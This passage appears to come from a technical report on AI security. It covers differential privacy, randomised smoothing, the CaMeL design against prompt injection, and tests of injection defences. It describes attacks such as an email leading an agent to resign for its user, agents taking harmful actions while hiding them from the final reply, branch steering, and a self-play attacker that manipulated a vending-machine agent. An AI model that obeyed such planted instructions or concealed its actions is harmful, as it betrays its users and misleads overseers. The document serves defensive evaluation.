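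2. Compute the gradient **g** of the loss separately for each record.
3. Limit the length of each gradient to *C* by replacing **g** with **g** / max(1, ‖**g**‖ / *C*), where ‖**g**‖ is its length.
4. Add up the limited gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every entry of the sum, and divide by *L*.
5. Adjust the parameters using this noisy average.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and repeat.

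If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.6 stays as it is. No record can then move the sum by more than 1. With σ = 4, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 4, which hides any single record. The noise matters less when the sample is large, because step 4 divides it by *L*. The standard deviation falls to about 0.007 with 600 records and about 0.00007 with 60,000. Private training therefore works best with very large samples, which require more computing.

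The accounting in step 6 has a large effect on the stated guarantee. Abadi and colleagues give the example of 10,000 training steps, each on 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For the same training and noise, the best earlier theorem gave a total ε of 9.34, while their tighter analysis gave 1.26. At a 1% false-positive rate, an ε of 1.26 limits an attacker to a true-positive rate of about 3.5%, while an ε of 9.34 allows almost any true-positive rate.

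Abadi and colleagues at Google mention the attack that recovered faces from a recognition model as an example of what an adversary can extract, so they knew of at least one such attack when they designed DP-SGD.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that was then the largest openly available one trained with differential privacy from start to finish. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, and each step used about 518,000 sequences. The noise added at each step was only 0.61 times the largest contribution one sequence could make. This was enough because the dataset held 13 trillion tokens, so any given sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a step.

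The table compares VaultGemma with a newer Google model of the same size, trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages on three tests: answering easy science questions (ARC-E), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
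| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss is largest on trivia, as one would expect, since a model has to memorise rare facts to answer such questions. The comparison probably overstates how much usefulness is lost to privacy, though, because Google's privately trained model, VaultGemma, used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. Sinha and McKenna (2025) point out in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the noise added for privacy also makes training less stable.

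The researchers also tested about a million samples of the training data for memorisation. They gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. VaultGemma reproduced none of the continuations, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

The guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than whole documents or people. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Under the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to as much as 14. Someone whose phone number appears on hundreds of web pages therefore has almost no formal protection, though the memorisation test suggests that the practical risk is small.

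### Gboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing errors. Google trains them by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update to the model from its owner's typing and a server combines the updates. Gboard's guarantee is stronger than VaultGemma's in one respect, because it covers everything that one device contributes. If someone uses only one device, the guarantee covers everything that person contributes.

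DP-SGD's privacy accounting relies on random sampling, but a server cannot pick phones at random because they take part only when they are charging and on a suitable network. Google therefore used DP-FTRL, which does not need random sampling but limits how often each phone contributes. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the resulting models on real users. The table shows how next-word suggestions changed.

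| Language | Earlier model | Change in accuracy | Change in share of suggestions users picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (Germany) | Simple word statistics | +12.5% | +8.3% |
| English (UK) | Simple word statistics | +7.7% | +3.3% |
| English (US) | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| English (India) | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.4% | +0.2% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.3% | +0.2% |

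The last three rows give the fairer measure of how much privacy reduces performance, and the reduction is close to zero. They do not isolate the effect completely, because the private models also benefited from earlier training on public web text. Still, the reduction is much smaller than VaultGemma's. Predicting the next word on a phone depends on common phrases, which noise leaves intact, and a keyboard model needs only a few million parameters.

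By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 differentially private language models for Gboard, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and ε between 0.994 and 13.69, according to *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024). Xu and Zhang describe ε = 10 as reasonable for machine learning and ε = 1 as strong. The Brazilian model reached 0.994 because more than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 training rounds and no phone took part more than twice. Smaller populations get weaker guarantees. Portugal had about 830,000 eligible devices, and its model had the weakest guarantee of the next-word models in the 2023 tests. By July 2025 every Gboard language model trained on user data had a formal guarantee, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

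These guarantees depended on Google running its servers as it claimed, which users could not check. In October 2026 Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a replacement that outsiders can inspect. Phones now upload encrypted typing data. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt it, and only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server's processor. The paper behind the announcement (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of an English model with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change noticeably, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

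The new model's privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous one. Epsilon grows roughly with the square root of this number, so it fell by less than half, from at most about 8.3 to at most about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. On the Gaussian curve, an attack's highest possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from about 12% to about 5%. The improvement came mainly from better scheduling. Once the data is on the server, the program can spread each phone's contributions evenly. In a comparison over 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of contributions per phone from eight to three.

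The new system replaces trust in Google's staff with trust in chips from AMD and Intel. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

### Differential privacy in an ordinary company

The assumption that one record holds all of one person's data is probably the first to fail in an ordinary company. If a bank trains its fraud detector with ε = 1 per payment, a customer with 300 payments may have an ε as high as 300. To protect all of a customer's payments together, the bank must limit that customer's total influence on the model, which takes more noise or more customers. Google can combine updates from millions of phones, so it can add noise with far less loss of accuracy than a bank with 50,000 business clients.

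There is a similar gap when a company privately fine-tunes someone else's model. The guarantee covers the company's own documents but not the original developer's training data, which the model may already have memorised. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* also warns that programming errors have made stated guarantees wrong. Xu and colleagues note that their own figures exclude the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning and assume that the phones follow the protocol.

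The best-documented uses of differential privacy are at Google and involve small models or simple statistics. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that private training on phones works reliably only for models of about 10 million parameters, and Google's new system had not gone beyond that size by September 2026. Google also uses differential privacy to study how people use its AI features. According to slides from the computing association USENIX (2026), a language model sorts conversations into topics and analysts see only noisy counts, with a user-level ε of 1 for discovering the topics. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer publishes travel statistics with ε = 2 per user per week, according to a list on the blog *Ted is writing things*. Over a year, the weekly values can add up to ε = 104 for one person.

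Firms other than Google can use the same methods. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, which Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, describes the library behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that fine-tune models on their own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that completes programmers' code. Neither shows how many companies have adopted these tools.

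### Randomised smoothing

Differential privacy uses noise to hide any one record in a dataset, and the same mathematics can be used to hide a small change to an image. Early versions of randomised smoothing used inequalities from differential privacy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

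The method takes an ordinary classifier *f*, makes many copies of an image *x*, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common answer:

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest Pr[*f*(*x* + *noise*) = *c*]

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*ₐ the probability of the most common class and *p*ᵦ that of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

*R* = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

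can alter the answer. With σ = 0.5, *p*ₐ = 0.9 and *p*ᵦ = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. An attacker who changes the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The shift does the most harm when the boundary between the two classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. A change of size *d* then lowers the top class's probability from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − *d* / 0.5). The probability reaches one half, where the answer can flip, when *d* is 0.64. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

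The radius measures total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with each value on a 0-to-1 scale. An attacker with a budget of 0.64 could change one value by about 163 of the 256 brightness levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each. If the attacker spread the change evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, each value could change by less than half a level. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, each could change by about 3 levels, compared with the 8 allowed on the RobustBench leaderboard.

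Larger changes, such as the stickers on the stop sign, fall outside the radius. Most rotations and crops also fall outside it, because moving an object slightly changes many pixels a lot. Smoothing can also certify a wrong answer, for example if the classifier consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

Cohen and colleagues measured the share of ImageNet photographs that their classifiers labelled correctly and could certify at each radius:

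| Radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger changes but destroys detail that the classifier needs. The probabilities are estimates, so each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Reaching that level of confidence required classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier returned no answer for 12% of images. An attacker could raise that share with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

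The first problem for a company is that randomised smoothing assumes attackers make only small changes. People who upload fake identity documents or stretched logos can make larger ones, which the certificate does not cover. This limit and the computing it requires make the method hard to justify for most products, and there is little public evidence of commercial use. It is better suited to narrower tasks, such as an offline check of a classifier whose input can vary only slightly.

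### Separating an agent's instructions from its data

To stop prompt injection, Simon Willison proposed in 2023 dividing an assistant's work between two models, so that the one that decides what to do never reads untrusted text. CaMeL builds on this idea. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task.
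2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls tools such as email or a calendar.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as a date, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which cannot call any tools.
4. The interpreter stores the second model's answer as a value with a tag that records where it came from and what the program may do with it.
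5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies, which are short pieces of Python code.

When a bank employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the planner writes a program that fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them and displays the result. A message containing an instruction to forward certain emails can distort the summary, but nothing gets forwarded because the program has no step that sends email. The message can't add such a step, however it is worded, because the planner never receives the message.

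Willison's division alone would not protect an employee who asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in a client's latest email. The program already includes a sending step, and an attacker who can write to the mailbox may get the second model to return a different address. With CaMeL's tags, a policy can block the message, or ask the employee to confirm it, if the address came from an untrusted source and the contract is confidential.

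Foerster and colleagues distinguish two protections. The fixed program guarantees which actions can happen, in what order and under what conditions. Protection against false values is only as good as the policies people have written.

The loss of performance on simple tasks is moderate. Edoardo Debenedetti and others, who developed CaMeL, reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also describes the loss as comparatively modest, and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several defences that rely on prompts or on restricting tools. However, AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design because its tools have clear functions and return tidy data, so a planner can write most programs in advance.

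### Successors from 2026

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are much harder to defend. They normally look at it before every click, which exposes them to whatever a web page displays. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program in advance with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie banner or a failed login. During the task, a second model looks at the screen and answers the questions written into the program, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

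With this protection, leading models kept at most 57% of their performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks, which shows how much capable agents gain from reacting to what they see. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, presumably because a written plan helped them more than isolation hurt them.

The design is also vulnerable to what the researchers call branch steering. An attacker cannot add a step to the program but can trick the second model into choosing the wrong branch. In one attack, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice, and the agent's routine step of closing such notices took it to the attacker's website. In another, the researchers used gradients to alter the pixels of an advertisement so that the second model returned the wrong place to click. Earlier research on adversarial examples is therefore relevant to this defence against prompt injection.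 Policies do little to prevent these attacks, because a click at a given point on the screen can have many different effects.

Two papers from autumn 2026 extend CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "the agent never sends an email after opening a salary file". This lets the system check a plan before running it, whereas CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with teams of agents. An instruction hidden in a database can reach one agent and travel to others in its messages, so protecting each agent separately is not enough.

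In a company, the weakest assumption is that the user's request contains only the user's own words. An employee who pastes a stranger's email into the request box can give an attacker's text directly to the planner. Some useful requests also conflict with the design. If an employee tells the assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the planner cannot write the program without reading instructions from untrusted data.

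Somebody also has to write the policies for every tool and keep them up to date. They must cover every way data can leave the system. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, confidential data left through a web address that the page loaded, so a policy covering only sent email would have missed it. If the policies require confirmation too often, employees may learn to approve everything.

CaMeL and these successors are research systems, and their published results come from benchmarks, not from companies' daily work. A company can still adopt the basic idea without the full design, for example by preventing an assistant from sending messages or loading web addresses during any task in which it reads outside email.

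## Tests of defences against prompt injection

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. In most commercial agents, the same model both reads untrusted text, such as an email or web page, and decides what to do next. The developer relies on that model, or on a separate filter, to recognise planted instructions. These defences have no security proofs, so the evidence for them comes from tests, and the results depend heavily on who is attacking.

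### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. For the bank's email assistant, the sequence starts with the developer's instructions and continues with the employee's request. When the model outputs a request to open the mailbox, ordinary software opens it and adds the messages to the end of the sequence. The model then processes the whole sequence again to produce its next step.

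Special tokens mark where each part of the input begins, but the model processes them with the same parameters as the rest of the text. No separate program prevents the model from following instructions in an email. Developers train models to put the developer's and user's instructions first, and the models usually do, but this learned tendency can fail on text that differs from the training examples.

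Programmers can prevent SQL injection by defining the structure of a database command before inserting a visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as part of the command. Language models have no equivalent step, because they use the same process to understand an email and to follow a request.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in an email would not work. An employee who receives the message "please move the meeting to Friday" from a colleague may well want the assistant to do it. Similarly, a programming assistant often has to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the model may not be able to tell either from the text.

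OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's browser agent. The attacker sent the user an email instructing the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

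### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defences to implement change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is untrusted, and adds an instruction about which part to attend to. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that an instruction planted there is not the last one in the prompt.

Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against either defence. People in the researchers' contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Much the same kinds of attack worked with these defences as without them.

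Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a similar idea. Reflection, an AI company, released Beam, its first open model, in November 2026. The company's agent software includes a short policy that tells the model to treat tool output as data and ignore any instructions in it. Reflection tested the policy on several models, with 949 attacks on each in its own version of AgentDojo.

| Model | Attack success without the policy | Attack success with the policy |
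|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

Without an attack, the policy changed the share of tasks that these four models completed by at most two percentage points. But every attack used the same fixed message, and Reflection warns that the results don't apply to attackers who adapt. Spotlighting also seemed excellent until it faced stronger attacks. The policy is worth having against careless attackers because it interferes so little with ordinary work, but a careful attacker can read its full text in the report.

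### Training and filtering

Adversarial training works much the same way for language models as for image classifiers. The developer collects planted instructions that fool the model, then trains it to ignore them and finish the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) described training Gemini this way, using an automated attacker to write realistic injections that targeted sensitive information. The company reported a lower attack success rate and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

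Some defences train a model on known attacks in the hope that it will also resist unknown ones. Nasr and colleagues examined three published defences of this kind, two against prompt injection and one against jailbreaks, and found all three vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

A filter model is a separate model that inspects text before the agent reads it, or inspects the agent's actions before the software carries them out. But the filter also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can look for wording that works on both models. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot got past such a filter.

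Filters must also let legitimate messages through. Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 emails a day, of which ten are malicious. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will block about 500 legitimate emails. The company may then loosen the filter, which makes it easier for malicious emails to get through.

Public comparisons of the same model with and without its safeguards are rare. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards therefore reduced the attacker's success rate by about a quarter.

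Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and the three trained defences. Attack success rose from near zero to above 90% against most of the 12. They used different benchmarks for different defences, following the original papers, so their figures do not show which defence works best.

The pattern resembles the earlier failures of image defences, and several of the same researchers documented both. They consider language-model defences in 2025 to be worse tested than image defences were a decade earlier. Many developers had tested their defences only against a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that they had not adapted to the defence.

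### A public competition

A defence that fails against specialists with a lot of computing power might still stop most other people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition open to anyone, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, for prizes totalling $40,000. Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attack tools, ran the competition with several AI laboratories and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

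Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one item the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read the reply rather than the long log of actions behind it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, or 8,648 in total. The table gives the rates for five of the models.

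| Model | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Gemini came last even though Google DeepMind had described its adversarial training of Gemini months earlier. Such training evidently varies widely in quality or in how well it carries over to new attacks.

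Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability in explaining how often attacks succeed. Across all the models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a test of difficult science questions was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, had similar scores, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

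The concealment condition makes the models look safer than they would be against an attacker who doesn't care whether the agent mentions the harmful action afterwards, as might be true of someone who wants to delete a company's files. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the other conditions. Only about 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions met them, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

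Other rules favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their filters, so the results are for the models alone. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is fair as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but a more skilful attacker could exceed the rates, and OpenAI later built one that did.

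The laboratories had a stake in the competition. Anthropic proposed it and commented on its design, and an Anthropic model performed best. However, participants saw the models under random names, which made it hard to favour one company, and most models faced a similar number of attackers.

Attacks developed on a stronger model can also threaten a company that uses a weaker one. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

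### What 0.5% means for a persistent attacker

At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker fails 199 times out of 200. If attempts were independent, however, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63%. At the 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 attempts would give nearly the same chance.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an assistant does ten kinds of task, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on one kind and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 0.5%. If an attacker picks one kind at random and tries 200 times, the overall chance of success is about 10%, because the attacker has a one in ten chance of picking the vulnerable kind and will then almost certainly succeed. Treating the attempts as independent, each with a 0.5% chance of success, would give 63%.

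The competition shows this effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would be expected to break about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. The comparison is rough because they could choose which scenarios to attack.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt on the screen-operating agent without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight tries, but the real attacker needed about 200. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts.

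Attempts also depend on one another in other ways that help the attacker. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. One person found a template that, with small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. After such a discovery, the next attempt is far more likely than average to succeed.

Chance also affects whether an attack succeeds, because a model can respond differently to the same text. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, though reruns on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. An attacker with a good template therefore has reason to try it more than once.

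For these reasons, a company can't use the formula to estimate its own risk from a published average. The bank's assistant may resemble the scenarios that nobody broke or the ones that attackers broke quickly. The bank can only find out by having people attack the assistant while it has its real tools and permissions.

### An attacker trained by self-play

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. OpenAI was already trying to improve automated attacks, and by December it had an automated attacker for its browser agent. This tool found a new class of attacks that had appeared neither in the company's human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. OpenAI says directly that the discovery prompted a security update, which included a newly trained model. However, its own staff had gone looking for such attacks.

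OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes a much stronger successor. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It learned by self-play, a method in which opponents improve by competing with each other:

1. OpenAI sets up a scenario with a task for an agent. It specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a file or a banner on a web page, and what counts as a successful attack.
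2. GPT-Red writes a planted instruction, observes how the defending model responds, and revises its text.
3. OpenAI's training program rewards GPT-Red if the attack succeeds. It rewards the defender for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
4. The program adjusts the parameters of both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. The process repeats across many scenarios and several defenders. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red earns rewards only by finding stronger and more varied attacks.

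The defender's reward in step 3 has to include the task. Otherwise a model could score perfectly by refusing to read any email.

The arrangement resembles the two-player problem that Mądry and colleagues used for images, with GPT-Red as the attacker searching for the worst allowed change. They could define the allowed changes to an image exactly and use gradients to find a harmful one, but nobody can list all the emails a stranger might write, and GPT-Red finds only attacks it has learned to look for.

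OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the Gray Swan competition, using scenarios that differed from those in its training. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The human figure is much lower than in the original competition, where participants broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios. OpenAI may have used different scenarios or allowed fewer attempts. GPT-Red's lead would still be large if the human figure were 35%.

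GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. As far as OpenAI's account shows, Andon Labs, which built the machine, had not trained the agent against GPT-Red, so this result is better evidence of GPT-Red's general ability than its success against the models it trained against.

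OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI reports that the model kept its ordinary abilities and that the low failure rate did not come simply from refusing more requests.

In a direct injection, as OpenAI uses the term, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect injection arrives through other content, such as a stranger's email to a bank's assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect injections in OpenAI's tests, about 75 times its 0.05% failure rate on direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

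Neither result is independent. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it with more attacks from GPT-Red. The test scenarios were new, but GPT-Red still tended to use the same kinds of attack and miss the same others. OpenAI also chose the scenarios and defined success.

A company's own attacker has some advantages over an outsider. OpenAI's attacker for the browser agent had access to the defending model's full reasoning, which the company does not disclose to users, and could try each attack in a simulator first. An internal attack can therefore be harder to resist than anything a criminal could attempt. The test is misleading only if the company assumes that a defence that stops this attacker will stop all others.

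OpenAI has partly dealt with this problem in its jailbreak tests. An attacker that had supplied no training data wrote half the prompts in a fixed test set for the company's next model. OpenAI still controlled both attackers, but a high score on the new half at least shows that the model learned more than one attacker's style.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from inside and outside the company. Gray Swan held five more rounds of its competition between early 2026 and August, and the card reports a test with 1,810 attacks from the first two of these rounds. Four tests now cover both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The security company PromptArmor ran the last of the four.

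| Test | What the percentage measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct injections | Attempts that succeeded | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, indirect injections | Attempts that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on a scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor | Success rate in its test cases | 33.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on all four tests, so it is very probably more resistant, but how much more is less certain. The failure rate fell 18-fold on OpenAI's own test of indirect injections and by a factor of three or four on the two outside tests. This difference is what one would expect if the model had learned to resist GPT-Red in particular as well as prompt injection in general.

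Even the Gray Swan result may somewhat overstate GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection. The version tested had its safeguards on, which may account for part of the gain. The test also reused attacks from earlier rounds, and nobody could design new ones for this model. After the first round, Gray Swan gave laboratories the attacks that had worked on their own models, so a laboratory could train against that type of attack before the next test.

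Progress elsewhere has been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and criticised Anthropic for disclosing this beneath a reassuring headline. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better, as the security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure, according to VentureBeat.

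### A benchmark from a security company

In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested models from many companies in the same way. The benchmark takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers have found. The attacks aim at serious harm, including data theft and ransomware. Some of the results were:

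| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Beam | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error imply roughly 200 trials per model, which is enough to distinguish Gemini 4 Carbon from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not those two from each other. Google ranks much higher than it did in the 2025 competition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro came last. Grok also improved greatly between versions 4.5 and 4.7.

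PromptArmor sells AI security services and benefits if models look vulnerable. It advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it had a reason to select attacks that work. OpenAI benefits if its models look secure, but both companies found GPT-6 Astra much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. That finding therefore deserves more trust than either company's percentages.

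### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

At least five open models appear both in PromptArmor's benchmark and in Reflection's test with one fixed message:

| Model | Reflection's fixed attack, without the policy | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 30.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 72.9% |
| Inkling | 43.4% | 39.0% |

The first four might look nearly safe to a buyer who saw only the first column. The order also differs between the two tests, since Inkling did far worse than Beam against the fixed message but far better in PromptArmor's benchmark. The fixed message is old and well known, so developers have had time to train against it. PromptArmor's attacks are newer, and its tasks are longer.

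A reported attack success rate depends on the unit of measurement as much as on the attacker. In the 2025 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 8.5%, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 8.5% on Gray Swan's later test, but that is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If attempts were independent, Gemini's rate would correspond to about a 74% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

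Reflection reports both per-attempt and per-scenario attack success rates for Beam from another Gray Swan test, in which an automated attacker made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. Individual planted instructions rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. A company and its critics could therefore cite the same test for opposite conclusions about whether the model was safe.

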